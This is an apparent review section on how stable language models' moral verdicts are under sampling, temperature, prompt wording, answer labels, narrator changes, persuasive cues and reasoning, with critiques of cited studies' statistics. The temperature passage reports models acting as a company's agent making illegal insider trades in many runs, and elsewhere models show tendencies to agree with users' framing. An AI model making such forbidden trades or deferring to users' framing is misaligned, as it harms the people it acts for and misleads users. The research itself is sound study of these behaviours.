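Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they reused the scenarios in 2024. They gave nine newer models, including Llama 3 and Mixtral, parallel forms of the test with different question types, at a temperature of 0.5. The models' answers agreed less across forms in the ambiguous scenarios, and Li and colleagues inferred that changes to the prompt more easily alter a model's answers when it is uncertain. This fits van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that, when the text changes, verdicts flip about twice as often on high-entropy disputes.

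Sampling alone could cause part of such a fall. Two answers from the same 80:20 distribution match only 68% of the time, against 98% for a 99:1 distribution. Comparing one answer from each form would therefore show lower agreement in ambiguous cases even if the form had no effect, while QF-C would stay at 1. A lower temperature reduces the mismatch from sampling but does not remove it. At a temperature of 0.5, an 80:20 split becomes 94:6 if a single token decides the verdict, and two answers match 89% of the time.

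Li and colleagues' explanation could still be correct, because the curve that relates considerations to choices flattens when one action is much better. Suppose a question form adds 1 to the difference *U* between the values of the two actions. This raises the probability of the favoured action from 50% to 73% when the considerations balance, but only from 98% to 99% when one action is much better. The same bias would therefore be much easier to see in hard cases than in easy ones. However, it would also lower QF-C in the ambiguous set, which is not what Scherrer and colleagues saw in their older models. Drawing many answers from each form on the newer models would show how much of the fall is due to sampling.

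Li and colleagues also scored the ambiguous scenarios for agreement with common sense, and the best model, Mixtral-8x7b, reached 74.3%. It is unclear what this figure measures, because no annotator identified a commonsense answer for these scenarios. The prompt that generated them only ensured that the first action followed a rule and the second broke it. If the score is based on that order, it measures how often a model follows the rule, and a model that chose to break a promise to prevent a greater harm would score lower without having chosen badly.

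### Newer models

Companies have since replaced the models in the original survey, and later studies that use its scenarios or measures mostly address other questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3 generally gave consistent answers when asked the same moral and subjective questions repeatedly. Of the four, o3 varied the most and produced the most extreme high-entropy cases. The models were told to take a clear stance and avoid neutrality, which may have made them look more settled than they would be in ordinary use.

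Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, studied whether models cooperate more when given a score of their similarity to each other. To calculate the scores, they gave five recent models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, 150 random questions from each of four benchmarks, one of them MoralChoice. Apart from response agreement on a very difficult knowledge test, similarity ranged from 62% to 99%. These figures do not separate MoralChoice's clear scenarios from its ambiguous ones. Two models that always agreed on the clear scenarios and answered the ambiguous ones at random would agree on about 75% of a random sample.

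High agreement between models would still be evidence that each model is stable. If two models answer independently, we should not expect them to match more often than either model gives its own most common verdict. If they agreed on 95% of the ambiguous scenarios when each answered once, that would therefore mean that each model gives its most common verdict at least 95% of the time on average.

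A more direct comparison would alter the clear and ambiguous scenarios in the same way. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes a suitable design, which puts a morally irrelevant passage before each scenario and includes a control run without it. Applying this design to both sets would show whether such passages change more verdicts in ambiguous scenarios than in clear ones.

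### Whose ambiguity?

Whether a model should be uncertain about the ambiguous set depends on whether its scenarios are ambiguous, and some do not seem to be. In one, a friend who has ghostwritten several successful papers for other students offers to write yours for a price, and you can pay him or write it yourself. In another, you can expose your employer's use of banned pesticides or stay silent. Many people would find these choices easy. A model that answers them decisively may be responding to clear cases that were mislabelled as ambiguous, so some of the decisiveness that surprised Scherrer and colleagues may be appropriate.

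Human judgments can help identify clear cases, but three annotators are too few to measure disagreement. If a population is split 80:20, three people drawn at random will all agree 52% of the time, as will three runs of a model with the same split. The MoralChoice annotators all came from English-speaking countries, mostly the United States, so their agreement shows at best that a case is clear to people there.

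A larger sample would measure how much people disagree, not how uncertain each person is. A group can split evenly on assisted suicide even though every member is sure of the answer, or everyone can lean slightly the same way and find the decision painful. A model's verdict distribution does not correspond neatly to either disagreement or individual uncertainty. An even split may reflect the range of opinions in the training text, evenly balanced considerations in the case, or neither.

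Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, gave 472 moral scenarios in Chinese to four models and 30 Chinese university students. The models also rated their certainty in each choice from 1 to 3, and later defended it in a debate against another model. ChatGPT and Gemini made choices close to the students' and held to them firmly, while the Chinese models Ernie and ChatGLM were more ambivalent. With only 30 students, the margin of error on an evenly split scenario is about 18 percentage points either way, so the sample can distinguish near-consensus from real disagreement but not much more. The self-ratings should also be checked against repeated answers, because a model could report being extremely certain each time and still choose differently from one run to the next.

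In a separate test, Liu and colleagues asked the models whether words for bad conduct described something immoral. The models were generally less likely to judge individual misconduct immoral than misconduct in family life. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that individual morality is more ambiguous and that society has clearer rules for families. They may be right, but they inferred people's norms from the models' answers, so it would be circular to then use the ambiguity of those norms to explain why the models hesitated. It would also be circular to select ambiguous dilemmas by a model's entropy and then report that the model is less certain about them.

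### Where a feature's effect shows

Feature attribution needs verdicts that change when the case changes. In the pedestrian scenario, a researcher could vary the pedestrian's age, the driver's hurry and whether the crossing is legal, and a competent model would slow down every time, so every AMCE would be 0. The model might still give these features some weight, because the harm of hitting someone may outweigh them all. Ambiguous cases leave more room for a feature to make a difference, but the model's verdicts on them also vary more from one run to the next.

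A handwritten MoralChoice dilemma illustrates the trade-off. A friend with a gambling addiction is about to squander all their money, and you can freeze their account. Suppose a researcher varies the sum at stake and whether the friend once asked you to step in if this happened. For an imaginary model, each tenfold increase in the sum adds 2 to the value *U* of freezing the account, and the friend's request adds 1. The last column shows roughly how many answers to each version the researcher would need for an 80% chance of detecting the request's effect at the 5% significance level.

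| Sum at stake | Freezes, no request | Freezes, with request | Difference (points) | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 2% | 5% | 3 | 570 |
| $200 | 12% | 27% | 15 | 110 |
| $2,000 | 50% | 73% | 23 | 66 |
| $20,000 | 88% | 95% | 7 | 230 |
| $200,000 | 98% | 99% | 1 | 1,500 |

The request has the same weight in every row, but a researcher who tested only the smallest and largest sums would conclude that it hardly matters. Answers are noisiest at $2,000, where the model is evenly split without the request, but the researcher needs the fewest answers there because the effect grows faster than the noise. A small change in *U* shifts the probability *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), while the standard deviation of a single answer grows only with the square root of that quantity. The information an answer provides about a feature's weight is therefore proportional to *p*(1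 − *p*). Compared with an even split, an 80:20 split provides 64% as much information per answer, a 95:5 split 19% and a 99:1 split 4%.

Dilemmas are thus informative when the model's answers split between about 10:90 and 90:10, provided the split comes from weighing the considerations rather than from choosing at random. A biased question form also distorts the answers most in this range, as the earlier example of adding 1 to *U* showed. A dilemma is good for attribution if the answers split similarly in every question form and shift when the researcher changes something that ought to matter, such as the sum. Keeping only dilemmas that meet the 0.7-bit certainty threshold would discard everything between 20:80 and 80:20, the most useful part of the range.

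This approach works even if a model gives the same verdict on every run, as long as the verdict varies between versions of the dilemma. A very decisive model, for example, might always leave the account alone at sums up to $2,000 and always freeze it at larger ones. Testing a range of sums would locate the switching point, and repeating the test with the friend's request would show how far the request moves it. In the table, the request has the same effect as multiplying the sum by about 3.2, because it adds half as much to *U* as a tenfold increase does. The researcher could find the same ratio in a model whose verdict never varies between runs.

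MoralChoice has few such intermediate cases by design, because it excludes ambiguous scenarios from one set and unambiguous ones from the other. The prompt for the ambiguous set suggests a way to fill the gap, which is to start from a clear rule and add reasons to break it. Li and colleagues did something similar with 228 questions about conflicts such as the one between a company's profits and its users' privacy. Most models made the ethical choice more than 90% of the time. When the researchers used persuasive techniques to make the less ethical option more appealing, ChatGPT's score fell by over 20%. This does not reveal the weight of any feature, because persuasive language is not a fact about the case, but it does show that a nearly unanimous verdict can still change when the other option is made more appealing.

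## How often do verdicts change when only the wording or format changes?

Suppose a model says a woman was not wrong to refuse to lend her brother her car, then blames her after a researcher edits the prompt. If the edit only reordered the possible answers, the verdict depended on more than the facts of the dispute. But the new verdict may be reasonable if the edit added that her friends all thought she had overreacted, because their opinion is some evidence of how she behaved.

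A flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the edit changed. Changing the option order, answer labels or punctuation adds no information about the case, so it should not change the verdict. Retelling the story from an outside observer's point of view keeps the events the same but may change what a reader infers about them, and a persuasive cue often adds a fact. Changing the instruction can change the question being asked. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), all 12 models chose a compromise or a reframed option more often when the prompt stressed resolving the conflict than when it was neutral.

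### Labels, order and punctuation

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated Takemoto's self-driving-car test on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and got almost the same AMCEs. Oh and Demberg then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" without changing any of the 50,000 dilemmas. Almost every valid answer was now "(B)", and nearly all the AMCEs changed sign.

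A model that always picks "(B)" should have AMCEs of 0, like the first-option model in the rescue example. This model had nonzero AMCEs because Takemoto's program had distributed the features unevenly between the options. In 6,256 of the 8,342 dilemmas that varied the number of people, the first option spared the larger group. Always choosing the first option would therefore give an AMCE of 0.50 for number, and always choosing the second would give −0.50. Oh and Demberg balanced the options, and many of the preferences they measured differed substantially from those in the original study.

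For the balanced dilemmas, they compared 16 versions of the prompt, eight with each pair of labels. The table gives the share of valid answers that differed from the answers to the original prompt. The labels stayed "Case 1" and "Case 2" in every row except the first.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
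| Labels swapped, texts in place | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Texts swapped, labels in place | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Double bar between sections | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| Final instruction phrased as a question | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |

A preference for one position fits Mistral's pattern better than a preference for one label, which is Oh and Demberg's explanation. Mistral mostly chose the same text when the labels changed places, but mostly switched to the other text when the texts changed places.

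The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and did not report how often repeating the same prompt gives a different answer. For Llama 3.1 70B, four cosmetic changes (two kinds of separator, the question ending and a ban on starting with "I") each changed between 10.9% and 11.7% of answers. Such similar rates suggest a shared cause, most likely sampling. If the model's answers split 94:6 on every dilemma, two runs of an unchanged prompt would differ 11% of the time. Sixteen runs would all agree on only 37% of dilemmas, so sampling probably explains a good part of why only 12.6% of dilemmas got the same answer from all 16 prompts. Relabelling and reordering changed nearly twice as many answers as the cosmetic edits, or more, so they clearly had an effect beyond sampling.

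Choices were much steadier for some features than for others. For each of six features, Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 dilemmas in which the groups differed only in that feature. They counted a flip whenever the model did not give the same answer to the original prompt and two variants. Llama 3.1 70B flipped on 16% of choices between people and pets and 22% of those between larger and smaller groups, but on 59% for age, 59% for fitness and 70% for gender. Three coin tosses give mixed results 75% of the time, so the model chose between men and women almost at random. A model with no gender preference would do the same, because it would be forced to choose with only labels, position and chance to determine its answer. These flips are therefore compatible with an AMCE of 0 and are not a defect.

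The evidence suggests that the largest model had a fairly stable preference for people over pets and for larger groups, and much weaker preferences otherwise. It supports this better than Oh and Demberg's broader conclusion that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. The largest model could also follow the task. When one option killed the pedestrians and the other spared them, it chose correctly in 99% of cases with the "Case" labels and 94% with letters, though accuracy with letters fell to 79% when option B was printed before option A.

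These models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones also respond to format. In a yes/no question, the verdict, the word that expresses it and the place where that word appears all change together. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them for ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The test put 20 dilemmas to each model both as "do you approve?" and as "do you oppose?", and varied which answer came first. If *p*₊ is the probability that a model endorses an action when doing so requires a "yes", and *p*₋ the probability when it requires a "no", then

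stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and bias = p₊ − p₋.

A model that always endorses the action has a stance of 1 and a bias of 0. A model that always answers "no" has *p*₊ = 0 and *p*₋ = 1, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −1.

With "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had an average bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. Its yes/no answers therefore carried almost no information about the dilemmas. GPT-5.6-Luna's bias was only −0.08, but when the options were A and B, it favoured whichever letter affirmed the question, with a pull of 0.42. Reversing the order of the options cannot reveal this tendency. Huang could still recover the models' judgments by letting them answer in free text and having another model classify each decision. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and the resulting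 stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with those from numerical ratings.

Order and labels are the easiest influences to deal with, because a researcher can vary them independently of the scenario's features. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) calls it standard practice to present both orders. This keeps a preference for the first option from looking like a preference for the young, but it doesn't make any individual verdict more stable. A model whose verdicts rarely flip when the options are reordered may also still be unstable in other ways. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), rewarding a model for moral arguments that it scored itself cut order flips on MoralChoice's ambiguous scenarios from 14.3% to 6.6%, but on a separate test, the rate at which the model accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%.

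### Small edits to everyday disputes

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the story as well as the format. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of their 2,939 Reddit disputes in 11 ways, then collected 129,156 verdicts from the same four models as before. They did not use Gemini as a judge because models tend to favour text they wrote themselves. Three of the 11 rewrites were surface edits: removing an inessential sentence, changing a trivial detail such as the weather, and inserting a sentence of neutral trivia.

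Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts. Both found the core conflict intact in every post, and both passed 94 of the 100 overall. They agreed less about unintended changes, which one noticed in 19 posts and the other in eight. Their agreement rate implies an overlap of only one post.

The table shows how often the verdict on an edited post differed from the most common verdict in three runs of the original.

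| Model | Noise floor | Surface | Persuasion | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface flips fall largely within the noise floor. Even by their own figures, this isn't true of GPT-4.1, and their three-run floor is too high for this comparison, as explained earlier. If a model gives one verdict with probability *p* and the other with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, three runs disagree with probability 3*pq*, but a fourth run differs from their majority with probability *pq*(1 + 4*pq*), which is one-third to two-thirds as high. The comparable floor is therefore about 1–3% for GPT-4.1, 2–4% for Claude, 3–7% for Qwen and 4–9%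 for DeepSeek.

Surface edits thus seem to have flipped a few percent of verdicts, at least for the first three models. Some of these flips may have been justified. One edit, for example, removed the narrator's age, height and weight from a post about body image, and a careful judge might want to know those details. Still, the rates are low enough that, in models like these, small accidental differences between two versions of a scenario will rarely be mistaken for the effect of a feature.

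### Irrelevant passages

Longer additions to the prompt can have larger effects. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* tested 30 short narratives and 30 images, split equally between pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. In one pleasant narrative you have a leisurely breakfast, and in an unpleasant one a drunk man at a station tugs at your sleeve. The researchers put each narrative before the scenario, with the word "Later" in between. They calculated the probability of each answer from the models' token probabilities, so sampling noise does not affect the results. The table shows the average probability of the rule-following action in MoralChoice's clear and ambiguous sets.

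| Model | Clear: no passage | Clear: neutral | Clear: unpleasant | Ambiguous: no passage | Ambiguous: neutral | Ambiguous: unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% | 63.8% | 65.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% | 63.9% | 66.9% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 70.9% | 71.7% | 70.0% |

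The study's headline figure, a shift of over 30%, comes from Llama 3.2 3B alone. Most of that model's drop also appeared with a neutral passage, so it was due more to the extra text than to the unpleasant content. The passages average 941 characters, many times the length of a clear scenario. For GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study, the unpleasant passages made a difference of about one percentage point.

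The averages for Llama and Qwen moved less in the ambiguous set than in the clear one, which is surprising if ambiguous cases are easier to sway. However, an average can stay the same while individual verdicts flip, because a passage may push half the scenarios towards the rule and half away from it.

On 250 Reddit disputes, where the passage came before the instructions, Qwen3 4B changed much more. Its probability of blaming the narrator alone fell from 49% to 22% after a neutral passage and to 12% after an unpleasant one, while GPT-4.1's stayed at 5–6%. If a researcher keeps the passage the same in every version of a scenario, its effect cannot be mistaken for that of a feature. But the passage can still move a model to a different part of the verdict scale, where the features can have a larger or smaller effect.

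These passages are also arguably relevant, because MoralChoice asks what "you" would do and the passages describe what has just happened to "you". In one reasoning trace, Qwen3 4B inferred that an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and considered how that could affect the decision. This makes some sense when predicting what a person would do, but not when judging what they should do. Researchers studying moral judgment should therefore ask the model what would be right.

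### A change of narrator

The point-of-view edits in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far more than sampling can explain. In 37.9% of disputes, the verdict was robust to surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. The verdicts shifted from blaming one party towards blaming both or neither.

The Reddit posts were already in the first person, so the first-person edit only removed references to Reddit and its slang. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" This edit alone flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person edit, which calls the narrator "the main person" and uses neutral language, flipped 27.3%.

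Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the evaluation prompt between versions. For the original posts, the prompt asked whether the poster was "the asshole" and required the forum's abbreviations as answers. For the first-person rewrites, it did not mention Reddit and used labels such as "At_Fault". Oh and Demberg found that new labels alone can change many answers, so the 24.3% cannot be attributed to the change of narrator alone. The meaning of the question also changed, because someone can behave obnoxiously without being at fault, and the forum has its own customs about whom to blame. Testing the original posts with the new labels would show how much of the effect came from the prompt.

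Even changing only the narrator might justify a different verdict. People tend to present their own conduct favourably, so a reader has reason to discount a first-person account, whereas a neutral third-person account implies that someone has established the facts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites may alter how intentional an action seems or how close the people are. In a dispute about a gift, one rewrite turned "my ex" into "their partner". But a model has no more evidence for the third-person story than for the first-person one. A user who describes the same quarrel in both ways would be right to find opposite advice odd.

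Given this disagreement, it makes sense to treat the narrator as a feature, varying it along with the number of people harmed and reporting how much it matters. Otherwise, feature effects measured in first-person stories apply only to first-person stories. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) takes a similar approach to contextual changes that are known to shift people's judgments, such as emotional salience and closeness to those affected. It averages over prompt formats and answer orders so that format effects aren't mistaken for context effects.

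### Cues that add evidence

The remaining six edits in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study each added a persuasive sentence. Three pushed towards blaming the narrator, by adding self-doubt, other people's criticism or an admission of past behaviour such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". The other three pushed against blaming the narrator, by adding self-justification, other people's support or the other party's record of bad behaviour. A pattern of conduct is ordinary evidence about blame, while other people's opinions are weaker evidence and the narrator's own confidence is weaker still.

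These edits flipped 10.8% of verdicts, not far above the floor, but more verdicts moved towards blaming the narrator than away from it. Edits meant to increase blame moved 1,931 verdicts from clearing the narrator to blaming them and 601 the other way. Even edits meant to reduce blame moved 1,404 verdicts towards blame and 938 away from it. Sampling does not seem to produce the same tilt, since in repeated runs of unedited posts 15 verdicts moved towards blame and 20 away from it.

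Adding self-justification, in particular, tended to increase the blame on the narrator. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one, but three blamed him after the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-defence as a sign of low credibility. The edits often deleted text too, because Gemini had instructions to remove any statement that contradicted the new one. In one post, it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". The missing remorse, rather than the new sentence, might lead a model to blame the narrator more.

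In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) measured how much cues in a prompt shift moral choices, and in which direction. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, chose which of two groups to save. The groups had one to ten members and differed in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality. The models made each choice without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue favouring the other. One cue was "I personally would prefer to save [group]". On average, a cue shifted the share of choices by 15.0 percentage points, whereas rerunning the prompts without cues shifted it by 1.1. In 17.7% of the statistically significant cases, choices shifted away from the group the cue favoured.

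These cues provide little information about the people in danger. A user's wish could give a model a reason to comply, but it isn't evidence that one group has a stronger claim to rescue. A shift against the cue is even harder to explain as a response to evidence. An attribution study needs to treat such remarks like any other feature. If people who write about money also justify themselves more often, a researcher who collects real posts and ignores the self-justification will attribute its effect to money.

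### Which verdicts flip most

In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's main analysis, edits to the story flipped 54.0% of verdicts that blamed no one, 50.6% of those that blamed everyone, 29.8% of those that blamed the narrator and 8.9% of those that blamed the other party. The order is plausible, since a verdict that divides blame equally needs only a small change to become one-sided, but the rates themselves are doubtful. Elsewhere the study gives 30.2%, not 54.0%, for verdicts that blame no one. The four rates are also too high to average to the overall 12.4%. Verdicts against the other party make up 55.6% of the total, so if the rest flipped at 29.8% or more, the average would be at least 18%.

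In 42% of flips, the old and new verdicts both blamed the narrator or both cleared them. This share varies greatly by model. Over all 11 edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen flipped at similar rates, about 12% and 13%, but only about 3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts switched between blaming and clearing the narrator, compared with about 10% of Qwen's. A researcher who wants to explain whether the narrator gets the blame should count only these switches when measuring stability.

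Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested whether a model's entropy on an unedited dispute predicts flips. When they excluded the reference run from the entropy calculation, the correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Their abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71 but doesn't mention excluding the run, so the lower figures are safer to use. In their fitted model, the probability of a flip rises from 15–25% at a normalised entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4.

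They infer that edits change the verdict in ambiguous cases, but much of this rise would occur without any edits. With five categories, a normalised entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a 65:35 split between two verdicts. Two identical runs would then differ about 45% of the time, which is the middle of the predicted range. At an entropy of 0.05, identical runs would differ only about 3% of the time, so the edits seem to account for most of the flips on steady disputes. The predictions are rough, since even the lowest exceeds the overall flip rate of 12.4%. They suggest that high entropy mainly identifies verdicts that would have changed without an edit, and that a change in the story can still flip a verdict with low entropy.

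### Changing the task around the dispute

For the protocol study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 100 unedited posts and 100 texts with each of the 11 edits, or 1,200 texts in total. All four models judged each text under three new protocols, giving 14,400 evaluations. In the first protocol, the models were asked to explain their verdict before giving it. The second moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message where developers usually put standing instructions. In the third, unstructured protocol, the models received only the text, and another model sorted their free-form replies into the five categories.

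On the unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, putting the instructions in the system prompt changed 22.5%, and the unstructured protocol changed 55%. Each figure comes from 100 posts and four models. The system-prompt results ranged from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1. In the published prompts, the system-prompt version also shortens the definitions of the verdicts, so placement is not the only difference.

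Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that protocol matters more than any edit to the story, but the comparison is unfair for the two structured changes. They chose the 1,200 texts so that GPT-4.1 had given each of the four verdicts equally often, so half the sample came from the two most fragile categories. Taken at face value, the category rates in their main analysis imply that edits to the story would flip about 36% of verdicts in such a balanced sample. They also do not report this sample's noise floor, which is probably higher than the full set's.

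Many of the apparent flips in the unstructured result may be classification errors. On a validation sample, the classifying model agreed with two human raters on the five categories only 48% and 56% of the time, and it chose "no verdict" for 40% of replies, compared with 15–19% for the raters. It was much more reliable on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.90. Of the flips on that question, 775 cleared the narrator and 100 blamed the narrator. The share of verdicts against the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%.

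A verdict should ideally stay the same whether the model gives it before or after its explanation, and wherever the instructions appear, because neither change adds evidence about the dispute. Asking for open-ended advice is a different task, and a friend giving advice may reasonably avoid assigning blame. The effects of a dispute's features in a forced-choice study may therefore not apply to the advice that users receive. If a model blames the narrator in only 9% of its free-form replies, those features can change that rate only slightly, even if they have large effects when the model must choose.

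## Do lower temperature, reasoning or an option to abstain make verdicts more stable?

A researcher who gets unstable verdicts can lower the temperature, choose a model that reasons before it answers, or let the model abstain. Each of these changes the answers, but none reliably removes a model's sensitivity to how the question is asked.

### Lower temperature

Temperature 0 removes random sampling, but the model's token scores still depend on the prompt. Suppose a model scores action 1 higher than action 2 by 0.2 in one question form and lower by 0.2 in another. At temperature 1, it chooses action 1 in 55% of answers to the first form and 45% to the second, and QF-C is 0.99. At temperature 0, it always chooses action 1 in the first form and never in the second, so QF-C falls to 0 even though test–retest agreement rises from about 50% to 100%. A researcher who used only one form would see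 a unanimous verdict despite the model's weak preference.

Temperature 0 distorts feature effects in the same way. A feature that raises an action's share from 55% to 90% has no visible effect, while one that raises it from 49% to 51% seems to decide the verdict.

Temperature can greatly change how often a model makes a given choice, according to an appendix to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans used a published scenario in which a model, acting as a company's agent, can make an illegal insider trade. They ran seven models at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 runs at each. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the trade. Mistral Small 3.2 made it in 59–76% of runs, slightly less often as the temperature rose. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% at temperature 0 to about 30% at 0.7 and above. DeepSeek V3.1's rate rose from 5.3% at temperature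 0 to 53.3% at 0.6, then declined.

These models wrote a whole message, and temperature affects every word that leads up to the decision. If a single token decided the verdict, raising the temperature would move a model steadily towards an even split, without the later decline. Suppose a model can open its message in eight ways. One opening has a probability of 30% and always leads to a refusal to trade. The other seven have a probability of 10% each and always lead to the trade. At temperature 1 the model trades in 70% of runs. At 0.5 it trades in 44%, at 0.25 in 8%, and at 0 never, because the software always takes the most likely opening. Testing at temperature 0 would then produce a unanimous refusal, although the model refuses in only 30% of runs at temperature 1. Something similar could explain DeepSeek's rise, though not its decline above 0.6.

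Temperature 0 did not make the answers repeatable. A deterministic model would make the trade in all 300 runs or in none, but DeepSeek made it in about 16 runs and Mistral in between 59% and 76%. Rounding errors from batching are a likely cause, since one changed word early in a long message can alter all the text that follows. When the researchers repeated the 300 runs six times, the rates varied by 3–10 percentage points, whatever the temperature. Sampling explains variation of that size at higher temperatures (with a true rate of 50%, six such batches typically span about 7 points), but at temperature 0 the rates should not vary.

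Wording also affects a model's choices when the temperature is fixed. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.3 70B's rate of illegal trades ranged from 0% to 88.7%, depending on surface details such as the company's name. The three models that never made the trade in the temperature test also never made it in 27,000 runs with altered details. They may refuse insider trading however a prompt describes it, or they may have learned to recognise a published test, but these data don't show which.

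If a study needs a single verdict per dilemma, taking the majority of many answers at an ordinary temperature is safer than taking one answer at temperature 0. If a model chooses one of two actions 80% of the time, the majority of 15 answers will favour that action 99.6% of the time. If it chooses the action 55% of the time, the majority will favour it only 65% of the time, so repeating the procedure would reveal the near-tie that temperature 0 hides.

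### Reasoning before answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a trace, before it answers. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that one such model, OpenAI's o1-mini, gave more utilitarian answers than the non-reasoning GPT-4o to two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the footbridge dilemma, saving the five requires pushing a person off a bridge into the trolley's path. The utilitarian answer in both is to sacrifice one person to save five.

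*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the test with four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and told the model to answer only with yes or no and the number of deaths. Other versions swapped the order of "yes" and "no", described the scenario in full, or asked whether the action was morally permissible. The table shows the percentage of utilitarian answers out of 100 for each prompt, with refusals and unclear answers in brackets.

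| Dilemma | Model | Original | Order swapped | Described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | GPT-4o | 14 (69) | 14 (72) | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley | GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley | o3-mini, reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley | o3, reasoning | 86 (14) | 94 (6) | 94 (6) | 97 (2) |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0 (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
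| Footbridge | o3-mini, reasoning | 2 (86) | 2 (52) | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge | o3, reasoning | 5 (55) | 6 (28) | 43 (30) | 9 (3) |

Himmelreich concludes that on the trolley problem, reasoning made the models more robust to changes in the prompt but not more utilitarian. The table alone supports this only weakly, because GPT-4o-mini, which did no reasoning, was about as steady as o3. A variant that asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?", so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, gives better evidence. GPT-4o-mini still answered "yes" 91 times out of 100, which suggests that its steadiness came partly from a tendency to agree. The reasoning models adjusted to the reversed question. O3-mini switched to "no" every time, and o3 did so 89 times and never said "yes".

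On the footbridge dilemma, the two reasoning models gave the utilitarian answer 71% and 43% of the time when the prompt described the scenario, while the non-reasoning models never did. But GPT-4o-mini approved of pushing in 92% of answers when asked whether pushing is permissible. That isn't necessarily inconsistent with its other answers, because an action can be permissible without being what someone should do. This variant therefore changes the question as well as the wording.

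The reasoning models were less stable on the footbridge dilemma. Two of o3-mini's answers to the described version, picked at random, would agree only 59% of the time, whereas GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 100 runs. Reasoning was therefore associated with more stability on one dilemma and less on the other. It may not have caused either difference, since o3 and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides whether they write a reasoning trace. Running the same model with reasoning on and off would be a cleaner test.

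Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models on the 1,200 Reddit texts from their protocol study. The overall flip rate was 19.4%, with individual models ranging from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They conclude that reasoning does not remove instability. They note that this rate is close to the 22–28% they found when they compared structured protocols on non-reasoning models, and well above the 12.4% average for edits to the story.

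The comparison with 12.4% is biased against the reasoning models, because the 1,200 texts over-represent fragile verdicts. The number of comparisons used to calculate the 19.4% is also unclear. The study's appendix lists only 168 flips for reasoning models, which would imply about 870 comparisons, but four models judging 1,200 texts even once would produce 4,800 verdicts. The result is reasonable evidence that reasoning models still change their verdicts on everyday disputes, but it can't show whether they do so more or less than other models.

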